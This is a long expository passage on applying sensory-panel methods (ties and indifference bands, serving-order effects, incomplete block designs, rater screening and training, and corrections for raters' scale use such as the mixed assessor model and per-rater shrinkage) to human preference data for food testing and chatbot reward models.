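Forced choice makes people name a winner even when they can't tell the samples apart. To allow for a third answer, analysts add an indifference band, γ, to Thurstone's model. The taster answers "no difference" whenever the perceived difference lies between −γ and γ. Erarslan, Sevilla Salcedo and colleagues (2025), in *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, who use this model to choose successive settings for a food-processing machine, give the three probabilities, which in the notation used here are

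P(A) = Φ((Δ − γ)/(√2σ)),

P(B) = Φ((−Δ − γ)/(√2σ)),

P(no difference) = 1 − P(A) − P(B).

If Δ = 0.5, σ = 1 and γ = 0.5, then P(A) is Φ(0), or 50 percent, and P(B) is Φ(−0.71), or 24 percent. The remaining 26 percent of answers are "no difference". Under forced choice, A would win 64 percent of the time.

If an analyst discards the ties, A wins 50 of every 74 decided votes, or 68 percent. The simple formula then gives a gap of 0.65, although the true gap is 0.5. Counting each tie as half a vote for each side gives A 63 percent and a gap of 0.47. Both errors grow as the band widens. If γ is 1.5, 68 percent of answers are ties, and the estimated gap is 0.97 with ties discarded and 0.29 with ties split.

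Forced choice recovers the correct gap of 0.5 only if people who would have said "no difference" still lean toward the sample that seemed slightly better. If they pick at random, forcing them has the same effect as splitting the ties. In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) assume that these people pick at random and prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model then learns gaps that are too small. For instance, if equally good answers would tie a third of the time, the model learns a gap of 0.90 when the true gap is 1. A developer can test the assumption by asking people who said "no difference" to choose anyway. If their choices favor the sample that other people prefer, forcing a choice adds information.

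Shrunken gaps don't change which yogurt ranks first, but they matter when the optimizer weighs the reward against something else, such as the cost of ingredients. A real improvement may then look too small to justify the extra cost.

Discarding ties distorts the size of the win, but it does much less harm when the only question is which sample is better. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that a 90 percent chance of detecting a preference takes about 2.63/δ² judgments, where δ is the distance between the winner's share of votes and one half. In the example with γ = 0.5, forced choice would need about 138 comparisons. If ties were allowed and then discarded, 85 decided votes would be enough, and collecting them would take about 115 comparisons.

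The remedy is to model the ties. In simulations by Erarslan and colleagues, estimating γ from the data instead of setting it to zero improved the ordering of candidates on all seven test problems. On one, it raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from 82 to 90 percent. The simulated raters followed the model exactly, so gains with real people may be smaller. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk recommend forced choice when the software can't model ties, and note that fitting the band properly requires answers to pairs of identical samples. With γ = 0.5 and σ = 1, only 28 percent of people would say that two identical yogurts were the same, and the rest would say they preferred one.

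*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 30 to 40 percent of votes in three public datasets of chatbot comparisons were ties. Ties were 37 percent more likely for the easiest questions than for others, while the gap between the two models' overall ratings made almost no difference. Lee found instead that ties were concentrated among closely matched models. In either case, the indifference band describes two answers, not the two models that wrote them. A tie on an easy question is good evidence that the answers are equally good but poor evidence that the models are, because a strong model and a weak one may both answer it perfectly.

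### Preference, strength and detection

A large majority can choose A over B while liking it only slightly more, because the share who choose A depends on Δ/σ, the size of the advantage relative to the noise. If A is better than B by 0.1 points on the nine-point scale and the noise is 0.05 points, raters choose A 92 percent of the time. If C is better than D by 2 points but the noise is 3 points, they choose C only 68 percent of the time. A reward model trained on these choices would score the switch from B to A as a bigger improvement than the switch from D to C.

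A majority vote can also hide strong dissent. Suppose 70 percent of people like a new recipe 1 point more than the old one, and 30 percent like it 4 points less. The new recipe wins the vote, but average liking falls by half a point. Some language model developers ask raters how strong each preference is. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its language model, describes a five-point scale from "much better" for one answer, through a tie, to "much better" for the other. Taking strength into account didn't change the models' ranking, so Cohere's win rates count strong and weak preferences equally. Strength matters more for optimization than for ranking, because optimization involves choosing which improvements to pursue.

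People can notice a difference between two things without preferring either. In *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement*, Jepsen and Jensen (2026) tested whether 92 listeners noticed differences and had preferences among recordings of speech, using four programs that remove noise. In triangle tests, listeners correctly picked the odd one out of three recordings 70 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected from guessing. When asked which of two recordings they would rather listen to, they stated a preference in 68 percent of trials, but those preferences often canceled out. On average, listeners liked one program's output as much as the original clean speech, even though they could tell the two apart.

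With food, too, people can easily tell two samples apart while liking them equally, as when one yogurt is too sour and another too thin. The unit a scale uses therefore matters. A just-noticeable difference (JND) is the gap at which 75 percent of people can see or taste that two samples differ. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk argue that a 75 percent preference needs a different name, since it measures a difference in quality. The band γ differs from both because it also depends on how willing people are to admit that they can't choose.

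Percentages from different tests aren't comparable either. *Fast likelihood evaluation for multivariate sensory discrimination models* (Greengard, Hong and colleagues, 2026) models the triangle test by assuming that the taster finds the two samples that seem most alike and picks the third as the odd one out. If two yogurts differ in sourness by exactly σ, people asked which is sourer will be right 76 percent of the time. In a triangle test of the same yogurts, they will be right only 42 percent of the time, because they have three noisy perceptions to compare and don't know what to look for. A developer who already knows that the recipes differ in sourness will learn more by asking tasters which is sourer.

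### The order of the cups

The same yogurt can get a different score depending on its place in the tasting order. Torrico and colleagues served a good, a medium and a poor grape juice in all six possible orders, each to 90 people. The average score for liking the taste was 5.7 for juices served last and 5.9 to 6.0 for those served earlier. A shift of that size couldn't change the ranking of these juices, since the best scored almost four points above the worst, but it could easily reverse the ranking of two similar yogurts.

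The previous sample can also affect the next one, which sensory scientists call a carry-over effect. A mediocre yogurt may seem worse after an excellent one (contrast) or better (convergence). Torrico and colleagues estimated carry-over effects of at most 0.15 points, none statistically significant, although they found a significant effect on the liking of color with another model. The participants had all three cups in front of them and could taste again, which may have weakened any effect.

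Palate fatigue depends on the food. Yoon and colleagues had some people taste a single vegan ramen and others taste the same ramen as one of three or five samples. The number of samples changed how much people liked the ramen, but the effect was weaker at home, where they tasted no more than one sample a day, than in the laboratory. For an almond drink, the number made no significant difference. Participants chose their own groups, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but the result fits the common view that strongly flavored foods tire the palate faster. *Influence of Live Music and Tasting Assessment on Hedonic and Emotional Responses* offers weaker evidence. The same wine received significantly lower ratings when served third, but only one of the five tasting events served it third.

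Panel leaders label cups with random three-digit codes, because people may assume that "A" or "1" is the best, and provide water and plain crackers between samples. *Preferences for Salty and Sweet Tastes Are Elevated* describes a procedure from the Monell Center that checks for order effects. People choose between two strengths of sugar water, then compare their choice with a neighboring strength, and continue until they settle on a favorite. After a three-minute break, they repeat the series with each pair in reverse order.

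No precaution removes the advantage or disadvantage of being first, so the order has to be balanced. If being first adds 0.3σ to a sample's perceived value, tasters will choose the first of two identical yogurts 58 percent of the time. Serving each yogurt first to half of the tasters cancels the effect. Stone warns against leaving the order to chance. If a coin toss decides it for each of 12 tasters, one yogurt or the other will come first for nine or more of them about 15 percent of the time.

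With more samples, the orders have to balance carry-over effects as well as position, which a Williams design does. For four yogurts, it uses the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB. Each yogurt appears once in every position and comes immediately after each of the others once. The more obvious set, ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, balances position, but B comes immediately after A in three of the four orders and never immediately after C or D.

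For chatbots, the equivalent is to hide the models' names and vary which answer appears first. Cohere's raters saw the two answers in random order, which works well enough with hundreds of comparisons. Fatigue and carry-over are easier to manage than with food because people can reread an answer. Position still matters when a language model does the judging, though. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026), people who compared arguments for their logic chose A 45 percent of the time and B 41 percent, and called the rest ties. The larger language models also chose A more often than B, and they declared fewer ties than smaller ones. A developer can have a model judge each pair twice, with the answers swapped, and treat a changed verdict as a tie.

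### More recipes than one person can taste

Ten recipes make 45 pairs, so a taster who judges three pairs per session would need 15 sessions to judge them all. An incomplete design avoids this by having each person taste only some of the samples. If developers already know roughly how the recipes rank, they can compare only neighbors in that ranking, which takes nine pairs. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk found in simulations that, for the same total number of comparisons, this was about as accurate as testing every pair and gave more stable estimates. But errors add up along the chain of comparisons, so the estimated gap between the best and worst recipes is the least certain.

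When nobody knows the likely order, a balanced incomplete block design is safer. Each taster's set of samples is a block, and every pair of samples appears together in the same number of blocks. Seven yogurts, for example, fit into seven blocks of three:

124, 235, 346, 457, 561, 672, 713.

Each yogurt appears in three blocks, and each of the 21 possible pairs appears in exactly one block. Seven people can cover every pair by tasting three cups each, and a developer can repeat this with as many groups of seven as the budget allows. Because each yogurt is compared with every other equally often, none gets an advantage from being compared mostly with weaker ones.

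In any design, chains of comparisons have to connect all the samples. If one group of tasters compares only recipes 1 to 5 and another compares only recipes 6 to 10, their choices can't show how the two sets relate. The same limit applies to reward models for text, because people usually compare answers to the same question. Their choices show which answer to a question is better, but not whether a good answer to one question deserves a higher score than a good answer to another.

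Incomplete designs can also confuse the effect of a sample with that of the conditions in which people judged it. Jepsen and Jensen used 45 recordings and had listeners compare only three of the ten possible pairs of systems on each. This let them include more kinds of background noise, but some pairs may have seemed easier to tell apart only because listeners compared them on more revealing recordings. Developers who compare chatbots can avoid this problem by testing every pair of models on the same mix of questions.

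## Selecting and training raters

Descriptive panels screen candidates before accepting them and train them before using their scores, because no serving order can correct for a panelist who barely tastes bitterness or who scores the same yogurt 3 one day and 8 the next. The usual guide is ISO 8586, from the International Organization for Standardization. The current edition, ISO's *Sensory analysis* (2023), describes a panel as a measuring instrument whose results depend on its members. A draft of that edition, ISO's *Sensory analysis* (2022), describes the stages from naive to screened, trained and possibly expert assessor, and puts a panel leader in charge of the training.

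### From candidate to panelist

Recruiters first ask about health, availability and motivation. Panel leaders usually recruit two or three times as many people as they need, according to *Recruiting, training and managing a sensory panel in odor nuisance testing* (Turek, 2021), which describes building a panel in Kraków to measure industrial smells.

Candidates then take tests of acuity. ISO lists tests of color vision, loss of taste or smell, odor recognition, texture, hearing and the ability to describe a sensation. Taste and smell need separate tests because people confuse them. In *Sensory Evaluation of Effervescent Nutritional Supplements*, Delompré, Martin and colleagues (2025) had panelists taste vitamin drinks with and without a blocked airway. The metallic "taste" of one drink disappeared when the airway was blocked, so a candidate with no sense of smell would miss it.

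The most sensitive raters aren't always the best. The European standard for measuring odor, EN 13725, excludes people with an unusually sensitive sense of smell as well as those with a weak one. To qualify, raters must begin to detect the standard's reference smell, an alcohol called n-butanol, at between 62 and 246 micrograms per cubic meter.

Trainees then learn the panel's vocabulary from reference standards. For example, a beer panel might learn "hoppy" by smelling and tasting lager with added hop oil.

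After that they practice putting samples in order of intensity. BSI, the British standards body, lists training among the uses of the ISO ranking method. Turek used ranking to select candidates too, asking them to put five strengths of n-butanol in order. The score was Spearman's rank correlation,

r<sub>s</sub> = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of samples and d is the difference between a sample's true place and the place the candidate gave it. Swapping two neighbors gives 0.9. The pass mark was 0.7, which a candidate just reaches by putting the weakest sample third and keeping the others in order. Of the 120 possible orders, 14 score at least 0.7, so someone who smelled nothing would pass about 12 percent of the time. Twenty-three of the 54 candidates passed, compared with about six if everyone had guessed. After 20 hours of training, 12 of them met the n-butanol requirement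 and joined the panel.

Scoring is harder than ranking because trainees have to learn what a number means. The beer panels described below used a 100-point scale and two reference beers for each attribute. For hoppiness, an alcohol-free Tuborg represented scores from 0 to 25, and a Jacobsen represented scores from 75 to 100.

Panel leaders traditionally give feedback after a session. Newer software immediately shows panelists whether each score fell within a target range. Experiments on vision and other skills suggest that quick, specific feedback helps people learn, but the evidence from tasting is weaker. In a 1966 study of wine, people improved whether or not they got feedback. The software's developers found that it trained a panel about as well as feedback after the session.

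The last step is a qualification test. Turek's panelists identified 10 odors in each of three sessions. Under the scoring system, taken from the 2012 edition of ISO 8586, a correct name earned 3 points, a general description 2, and a correct answer after discussion 1. The pass mark was 65 percent, and everyone scored above 80 percent. The test is fairly lenient, since a person who gave only general descriptions would pass with 60 of 90 points, or 67 percent.

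### Reading a panelist's scores

Panel leaders look for discrimination (giving different scores to different samples), repeatability (giving similar scores to repeats of the same sample) and agreement with the rest of the panel. Suppose four trainees each score the sourness of three yogurts twice, and an established panel's average scores rise in equal steps from yogurt 1 to yogurt 3.

| Trainee | Yogurt 1 | Yogurt 2 | Yogurt 3 | MSE | F | Correlation with panel |
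|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20, 24 | 40, 44 | 60, 64 | 8 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Ben | 30, 50 | 60, 40 | 35, 55 | 200 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Chloe | 48, 50 | 50, 52 | 52, 54 | 2 | 4 | 1.0 |
| Dev | 60, 64 | 40, 44 | 20, 24 | 8 | 100 | −1.0 |

The mean squared error (MSE) measures repeatability, and lower is better. For J samples scored K times each,

MSE = Σ(score − trainee's average for that sample)²/(J(K − 1)).

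The F value measures discrimination by comparing the differences between samples with that error:

F = [K Σ(sample average − overall average)²/(J − 1)]/MSE.

With three yogurts and two repeats, a trainee who perceived no difference would get an F above 9.55 only 5 percent of the time. Ana and Dev pass easily, and Ben's scores are mostly noise. Chloe has the lowest MSE but fails on F because she gives every yogurt nearly the same score, close to the middle of the scale. A low MSE is therefore little evidence of a good rater unless F is also high. Dev discriminates and repeats as well as Ana but has the order backward, perhaps from misreading the scale, and this error shows up only in the correlation.

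An older edition of the standard, ISO (2014), had an annex on choosing panelists with analysis of variance, the method that produces F values. PanelCheck, a free program, charts F values with lines at the 5 and 1 percent significance levels. Its Tucker-1 plot shows how closely each panelist's scores follow the pattern of differences the panelists share. Each panelist is a point, and a point near the outer ellipse means that the pattern explains nearly all of the variation in that panelist's scores. The points should also lie close together, because Dev's point would be near the ellipse too, but on the opposite side from Ana's.

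Even experienced panelists don't fully agree. In *Panel and Panelist Performance in the Sensory Evaluation of Black Ripe Olives*, López-López, Sánchez-Gómez and colleagues (2019) had 14 people with long experience of olive tasting score eight samples on 33 attributes in three sessions. As a group, they distinguished the samples on 12 of the attributes, and their average scores didn't change significantly between sessions. Yet one panelist gave a sample the highest score for skin redness, while another gave it the second lowest.

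### What training changes

Turek tested whether more training helps. Eleven of the 12 panelists trained for another 60 hours, with 13 new odorants and several test methods, and ranked 10 strengths of n-butanol before and after. Their points on the Tucker-1 plot moved closer together, indicating closer agreement, though the weakest samples remained the hardest to rank. The evidence is weak because there was no control group or significance test, and the panelists may have improved just by repeating the task. The main argument for longer training is that people who are sensitive to n-butanol may not be sensitive to other smells, and the ranking task didn't test this.

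The target that raters are trained toward matters, as well as the amount of practice. In *A Comparison of Two Sensory Panels Trained with Different Feedback Calibration Range*, Elgaard, Mielby and colleagues (2019) randomly divided 17 people into two beer panels and gave each panel nine one-hour training sessions. Feedback was based on scores from an earlier expert panel for the eight people on the fixed panel, and on their own average from the previous session for the nine on the self-calibrated panel. A score counted as correct if it was within about 10 points of the target.

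Both panels then scored five beers three times without feedback. The self-calibrated panel was significantly more repeatable on nine of 11 attributes, and the panels' F values did not differ overall. By the end of training, its scores had also ended up closer to its targets, averaging 10 points away compared with 16 for the fixed panel. That comparison is partly circular because the self-calibrated panel's target was its own average.

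The self-calibrated panel looks worse when measured against the expert scores. Its panelists received feedback that they were right whenever they matched one another. The experts' target for the maltiness of Carlsberg was 60. The fixed panel moved toward that target, while the self-calibrated panel settled at 30 to 35 and became more consistent. The self-calibrated panel's scores for the flavor intensity of Jacobsen also moved away from the experts' target.

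The fixed panel had failures too. In its last session it moved away from the target on five of the 11 attributes for Carlsberg, and it was less accurate than the other panel on hoppiness. The fixed panel trained in the morning and the other panel in the afternoon, which may have affected how they tasted beer.

The panels' maps of the five beers were very similar, with an RV coefficient of 0.92, where 1 means the same arrangement. But the coefficient ignores the overall level of the scores, so it doesn't show whether a panel scores everything too low. A reward model that only ranks beers might work equally well with either panel's data. But if developers pooled the data, the model would learn from conflicting maltiness scores for the same beer. Elgaard and colleagues recommend fixed targets where they exist, but new products usually don't have them.

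### An exclusion rule that doesn't explain the exclusions

Selection can shape a panel more than training. Castillo, Domínguez and colleagues (2026), in *Sensory Profile and Preliminary Acceptability of Fructose Syrup Produced from Yacon Extract*, kept 12 of 38 candidates to describe a syrup made from yacon, an Andean root. Candidates scored a reference syrup three times. The researchers excluded anyone whose scores had a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean) of 30 percent or more, and anyone whose scores differed from the group's consensus by more than 0.970 on a measure that combined all the attributes.

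The first stage removed 23 people, but only four of them had broken the 30 percent rule. The other 19 had coefficients between 20 and 30 percent, which is acceptable under the study's own grading. Castillo and colleagues say these candidates were also a "marginal" distance from the consensus, but do not define the term. Three people in the same range, at 20.4, 22.8 and 23.2 percent, joined the panel. The second stage removed three more candidates, so the stated limits account for seven of the 26 exclusions.

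The distance limit is also suspicious because one successful candidate had a distance of 0.969, just inside it. The researchers may have set the limit after seeing the scores.

The coefficient of variation also penalizes people who give low scores. A standard deviation of 1.07 is 23 percent of an average of 4.6 but only 17 percent of an average of 6.3. A candidate who finds the syrup weak is therefore more likely to fail than an equally consistent one who finds it strong. Candidates also scored only one syrup, so the procedure couldn't test whether they could tell different syrups apart, and someone like Chloe would have passed the first stage easily.

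The selected panelists still disagreed after 24 hours of training. On seven of the 16 questions, their scores had a standard deviation of at least 2.9 on a 10-point line, about what random marks would produce. Some questions were about personal reactions, such as how intense an emotion was or whether the syrup brought back memories, and no reference standard can teach people the right answers to those.

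### Whether panels manufacture consensus

The main objection to this process is that panel leaders keep the people who agree and then train them to agree more, so their later agreement may reflect the procedure more than the food. Suppose 70 percent of candidates score a sweetener 2 for bitterness and 30 percent score it 7. The average is 3.5, which is 1.5 points from the majority's score and 3.5 from the minority's. If the panel leader drops everyone more than 3 points from the average, the whole minority is removed. The remaining panelists all score the sweetener 2, and a reward model trained on their scores will treat it as mild for everyone.

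One reply is that agreement is a legitimate goal when raters name attributes, but not when they say what they like. Words mean what their users agree they mean, so teaching someone to tell "musty" from "musky" corrects a label without changing what the person smells, whereas someone who dislikes a yogurt has made no comparable mistake.

The reply is most convincing when something outside the panel determines the correct answer. Samples of n-butanol have a correct order of strength, so trainees who come to agree on it have improved. The reply is less convincing for the beer panels. People can learn a convention for what counts as a maltiness of 60, but the self-calibrated panel's growing agreement didn't show that its members had learned it. The reply fails for the sweetener, because the minority know what "bitter" means and do taste more bitterness.

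Panel leaders can partly distinguish candidates who need more training from those who perceive a sample differently. A candidate with a high MSE is inconsistent and may need more training. One with a low MSE and a high F who disagrees with the panel is worth retesting with unlabeled reference standards. If that person scores ordinary bitter solutions as others do but finds the sweetener much more bitter, they probably perceive it differently. Panel leaders may still want to leave such people off a panel that checks whether batches match, but a developer training a reward model should keep their scores and find out how common such people are among buyers.

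Panelists of average sensitivity can represent the average person but not the population's range of sensitivity, although Turek argues that they represent the general population. The people who complain about a factory's smell, for example, may well be the most sensitive.

The objection holds for ratings of liking. The recipe in the earlier example won the vote but lowered average liking by half a point. Excluding the dissenters would change the measured average from a half-point loss to a one-point gain.

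### Training people to fit a preference model

Developers who use RLHF usually assume a mathematical model of how people form preferences. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to make people's preferences fit the model. Participants learned the rules and rewards of a simple game in which a van makes deliveries on a grid, then compared pairs of short routes.

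The researchers studied three models of how people choose between routes. Under partial return, people prefer the route that has earned more points so far. Under regret, they prefer the route that gives up less compared with the best possible play. A van that collects a coin while driving away from its destination may therefore be preferred under partial return but not under regret. Under the third model, change in expected return, people prefer the route that raises the van's expected final score more. This model predicts the same preferences as regret unless chance affects the moves, so the researchers tested it separately in a version of the game with random teleportation. Rewording the question there raised the share of choices that fit the model from 67.8 to 69.4 percent, which wasn't a significant change. All three models use the same logistic curve as Bradley–Terry but apply it to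 different quantities.

The training experiment had three groups of 10 people, and each person judged 50 pairs. Two groups learned to calculate one of the quantities, studied a worked example and practiced on 12 pairs with feedback. The control group learned only the game. Other experiments displayed the quantity on screen, reworded the question, or trained people on one game and tested them on another. For the games without teleportation, the table gives the percentage of choices that matched partial return or regret, first for the control group and then for the group the researchers tried to influence.

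| Intervention | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | 48.6 → 75.3 | 55.9 → 75.8 |
| Training | 53.7 → 75.5 | 68.8 → 75.4 |
| Training, then a different game | 60.0 → 86.3 | 72.9 → 72.6 |
| Rewording the question | 54.8 → 65.2 | 69.9 → 68.7 |

Training clearly changed people's answers, although the groups were small and the significance tests were based on the number of answers rather than the number of people. Regret training didn't carry over to the new game. The regret-trained participants found it harder to concentrate and to work out the quantity, and the control group already followed regret fairly closely.

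However, the trained groups may not have been reporting preferences. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while people trained on partial return answered which path had the highest score so far. That is a factual question, closer to a descriptive test than to a liking test. When asked how often they agreed that the higher-scoring path was better, people trained on partial return averaged 4.2 on a scale where 7 meant "always", compared with 6.3 for people trained on regret. Partial-return training had therefore taught people to apply a rule that they only partly accepted.

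Making people's choices fit a preference model better didn't reliably improve the reward functions learned from them either. Training people to judge by regret led to reward functions that more often produced near-optimal driving. Training them to judge by partial return did worse than no training, even though their answers fit that model much better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to missing comparisons between routes that ended the game and routes that didn't, and results improved when they added 50 artificial comparisons of this kind. In the new game, regret training improved the reward functions without making people's choices fit the regret model any better.

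These models differ only when people judge a sequence of actions, so the results matter more for AI agents that work in many steps than for single chatbot answers. For such agents, developers can reasonably teach annotators whether to judge the work done so far or the position it leaves the agent in, because that clarifies the question. Teaching them which result to prefer would put the developer's preferences into the data. An untrained control group would show how much the instructions had changed people's choices, and asking annotators how often they agree with the rule would help show whether they were still expressing their own views.

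## Correcting for differences in how raters use a scale

Raters who pass every screening test can still score the same yogurt differently. Suppose Eva and Finn rate the sourness of three yogurts on a 100-point scale.

| Rater | Yogurt 1 | Yogurt 2 | Yogurt 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 52 | 58 | 70 | 60 |
| Finn | 18 | 42 | 90 | 50 |
| Average of both | 35 | 50 | 80 | 55 |

Eva and Finn put the yogurts in the same order, and both leave twice as large a gap between yogurts 2 and 3 as between yogurts 1 and 2. Their numbers differ because Eva starts higher and Finn uses a wider range. These differences do little harm if both score every yogurt, but annotators of chatbot answers usually score different answers. If Eva tastes only yogurt 1 and Finn tastes only yogurt 2, a reward model trained on their scores of 52 and 42 wrongly learns that yogurt 1 is more sour.

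Real raters differ about as much. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators scored aesthetic quality from 1 to 5. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores that were 1 or 5 ranged from 10 to 81 percent. They agreed more closely when they compared items in pairs, although some never declared a tie and others called up to a quarter of comparisons ties.

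### The mixed assessor model

Brockhoff, Schlich and Skovgaard (2015), in *Taking individual scaling differences into account by analyzing profile data*, proposed the mixed assessor model, which separates scale use from real disagreement. In simplified form, the score that rater i gives sample j on tasting k is

y<sub>ijk</sub> = a<sub>i</sub> + b<sub>i</sub>v<sub>j</sub> + d<sub>ij</sub> + e<sub>ijk</sub>.

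Here a<sub>i</sub> is the rater's baseline score, and v<sub>j</sub> is how far the sample lies above or below the average sample. The slope b<sub>i</sub> is how widely the rater spreads scores, and the panel's slopes average 1. The term d<sub>ij</sub> is real disagreement about the sample, which recurs whenever the rater tastes it, and e<sub>ijk</sub> is noise, which changes with each tasting.

The three yogurts have values of −20, −5 and 25. Eva has a level of 60 and a slope of 0.4, so her score for yogurt 3 is 60 + 0.4 × 25 = 70. Finn has a level of 50 and a slope of 1.6, so his score is 90. Subtracting each rater's level and dividing by their slope turns both scores back into the yogurt's value, 25.

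The model takes the sample values from the panel's own averages, so it can't correct an error that the whole panel shares. The self-calibrated beer panel settled on too low a score for maltiness, and that score would still be too low after this correction.

The traditional analysis gives each rater a level but no slope. It predicts a score of 60 + 25 = 85 for Eva on yogurt 3 and counts the 15 points by which her actual score falls short as disagreement, although she and Finn agree perfectly about how the yogurts compare. Counting those points as disagreement also weakens the test of whether the yogurts differ, because the test divides the variation between samples by the variation attributed to disagreement. For Eva and Finn, the F value is 1,050/378, or 2.8, and three identical yogurts would produce a value at least that high about 26 percent of the time. Adding slopes to the model reduces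 the disagreement between Eva and Finn to zero.

*The Multiplicative Mixed Model with the mumm R Package* (Pødenphant, Kristensen and Brockhoff, 2018) found the same pattern in real data. Eight raters each scored 12 combinations of television and picture twice. When they judged how much of the picture the screen cut off, their slopes ranged from 0.39 to 1.85. The differences in slope explained nearly all of the apparent disagreement, and the rest wasn't statistically significant.

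But the gain in statistical power is often small. For the sharpness of moving pictures, adding slopes to the model raised the F value only from 3.74 to 3.86. Brockhoff and colleagues analyzed 8,619 attributes from 369 sensory datasets and found that raters' slopes differed significantly for 45.3 percent of the attributes. Adding slopes raised the share of attributes on which products differed significantly from 60.3 to 66.1 percent.

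Yet the new confidence limits were wider than the old ones in 72.6 percent of cases. When slopes vary, a panel can be sure that two products differ but unsure by how much. In the television example, the slopes had a standard deviation of 0.47. With eight raters, that variation alone produces a standard error of 0.47/√8, or 17 percent, in the size of any difference. That uncertainty matters to a developer deciding whether a better yogurt justifies a more expensive ingredient.

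Some of the extra significant results may also be false. *Correcting for different use of the scale* (Romano et al., 2008) compared several corrections using 12 raters' scores for 14 cheeses. *Critical evaluation of assessor difference correction approaches in sensory analysis* (Smilde and Næs, 2023) shuffled the same scores to see what F values each correction would produce by chance. One correction, ten Berge scaling, tended to produce high F values even with shuffled scores, so a higher F after correction isn't necessarily stronger evidence. The 2023 paper also showed that the mixed assessor model can overstate significance when some raters are more consistent than others. Calculating significance from shuffled data allows a fairer comparison between methods.

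The model's separate estimates help panel leaders decide whether a rater needs correction or retraining. *Tutorial for the SensMixed application* (Kuznetsova and Brockhoff, 2016) describes software that reports each rater's level, slope, disagreement and repeatability. Suppose an established panel's scores rise by 20 points from one yogurt to the next. Chloe, the trainee who gave every yogurt nearly the same score, has a slope of 0.1. Dividing by 0.1 restores the 20-point spacing but also turns her typical error of 1.4 points into 14. Dev, who had the order backward, has a slope of −1. Dividing by −1 would reverse his scores and hide his mistake, when he may only need someone to explain the scale again.

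The software's full analysis requires every rater to score every sample equally often, with at least three samples. It also can't handle differences between sessions or carry-over effects. Few datasets of chatbot ratings meet these conditions, and many raters contribute only a few scores.

### Borrowing from the group

A slope estimated from a handful of scores is unreliable. Shrinkage deals with this by mixing a rater's own estimate with the group's:

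corrected slope = ω × own slope + (1 − ω) × group slope, where ω = τ²/(τ² + V).

τ² is the variance of true slopes across raters, and V is the variance of the error in this rater's estimate. Suppose that Finn's slope of 1.6 comes from a few noisy scores, so that V = 0.12, while true slopes vary little, with τ² = 0.04. Then ω = 0.04/0.16 = 0.25. If the group slope is 1.0, Finn's corrected slope is 0.25 × 1.6 + 0.75 × 1.0 = 1.15.

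The large adjustment is reasonable because a true slope of 1.6 would be three standard deviations above the group's slope, and chance variation in Finn's scores is a likelier explanation. If Finn scores four times as many similar samples, V falls to 0.03, ω rises to 0.57 and the corrected slope becomes 1.34. The same formula works for levels.

### PEBS

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applied this method to reward models for chatbots. The name stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage. The data came from PRISM, a public collection in which 1,500 people from 75 countries scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100 and chose between them. Raj trained a reward model on the choices, and it predicted 64 percent of choices correctly for people outside its training data. Raj then fitted a line for each of 1,394 raters who had given at least six scores:

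predicted score = α<sub>j</sub> × reward + β<sub>j</sub>.

The slope α<sub>j</sub> and level β<sub>j</sub> convert the shared model's reward to rater j's use of the scale without changing the reward model. Raj compared four versions by their root mean square error on scores withheld from the fitting. This measure gives extra weight to large misses.

| Version | Error in points | Compared with one line for everyone |
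|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 27.13 | 6.3% worse |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 | – |
| Separate line for each rater | 23.73 | 7.02% better |
| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.33 | 8.58% better |

The improvement is only about two points on a 100-point scale, and most of it comes from correcting for the raters' levels. Shrinking only the levels reduced the error by 7.46 percent. A similar correction helped even when Raj scrambled the rewards, because it is useful to know that someone usually gives high scores whatever the answer. Adding slopes reduced the error by only about one more percentage point.

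The gain was 7.55 percent when Raj predicted later scores from earlier ones and 5.88 percent when Raj withheld whole conversations. P-GenRM, a rival method that groups similar users, gained 8.13 percent on the second test but needs extra computation for each prediction. Shrinkage did worse than the single line when a rater had given around three scores and began to beat it at five, so Raj recommends waiting for five. Separate lines without shrinkage needed about 20 scores per rater to beat the single line.

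The closest replication used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts and responses were, and the error fell by 9.66 percent. For authors in another dataset, OASST2, it fell by only 1.21 percent. It fell by 18.24 percent on HelpSteer2, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because that dataset doesn't identify its raters, so Raj treated its five attributes, such as coherence and verbosity, as if they were five people.

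The correction failed worst in further tests on HelpSteer2. When Raj trained four base models to predict coherence, the correction reduced the coherence error by 42 percent with Phi-3-medium but increased it by 171 percent with Llama-3-8B and by 110 percent with Yi-1.5-34B. The result with Mistral-Small was inconclusive. When Raj trained the same models on verbosity instead, the correction reduced the coherence error by 42 to 43 percent with all four but increased the verbosity error.

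The two models that failed on coherence gave nearly the same prediction for every answer, which makes a slope hard to estimate. Raj doesn't claim that this caused the failures, but the difficulty is a good reason to check the spread of a reward model's predictions before fitting a line to them.

### Scales with only a few answers

PEBS assumes roughly continuous scores with bell-shaped variation between raters. On MultiPref, where people chose among five ordered answers, Raj's formula predicted an 18 percent improvement, but the actual improvement was 0.5 percent. A straight-line correction assumes equal steps between answers, but the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" may not be the same size as the step before it.

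A many-facet Rasch model drops that assumption. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used one to study how language models rate hate speech. It calculates the odds that a rater chooses answer k over the answer just below it:

log(p<sub>k</sub>/p<sub>k−1</sub>) = θ − δ − α − τ<sub>k</sub>.

In this formula, θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how extreme the survey question is, and α is the rater's severity, or reluctance to call something hateful. The threshold τ<sub>k</sub> (unrelated to the τ² of shrinkage) lets the steps on the scale differ in size. Each extra unit of severity divides the odds of the higher rating by 2.7 at every step. The model therefore corrects for a rater's tendency to rate high or low overall, but not for a habit of avoiding both ends of the scale, unless analysts give each rater separate thresholds.

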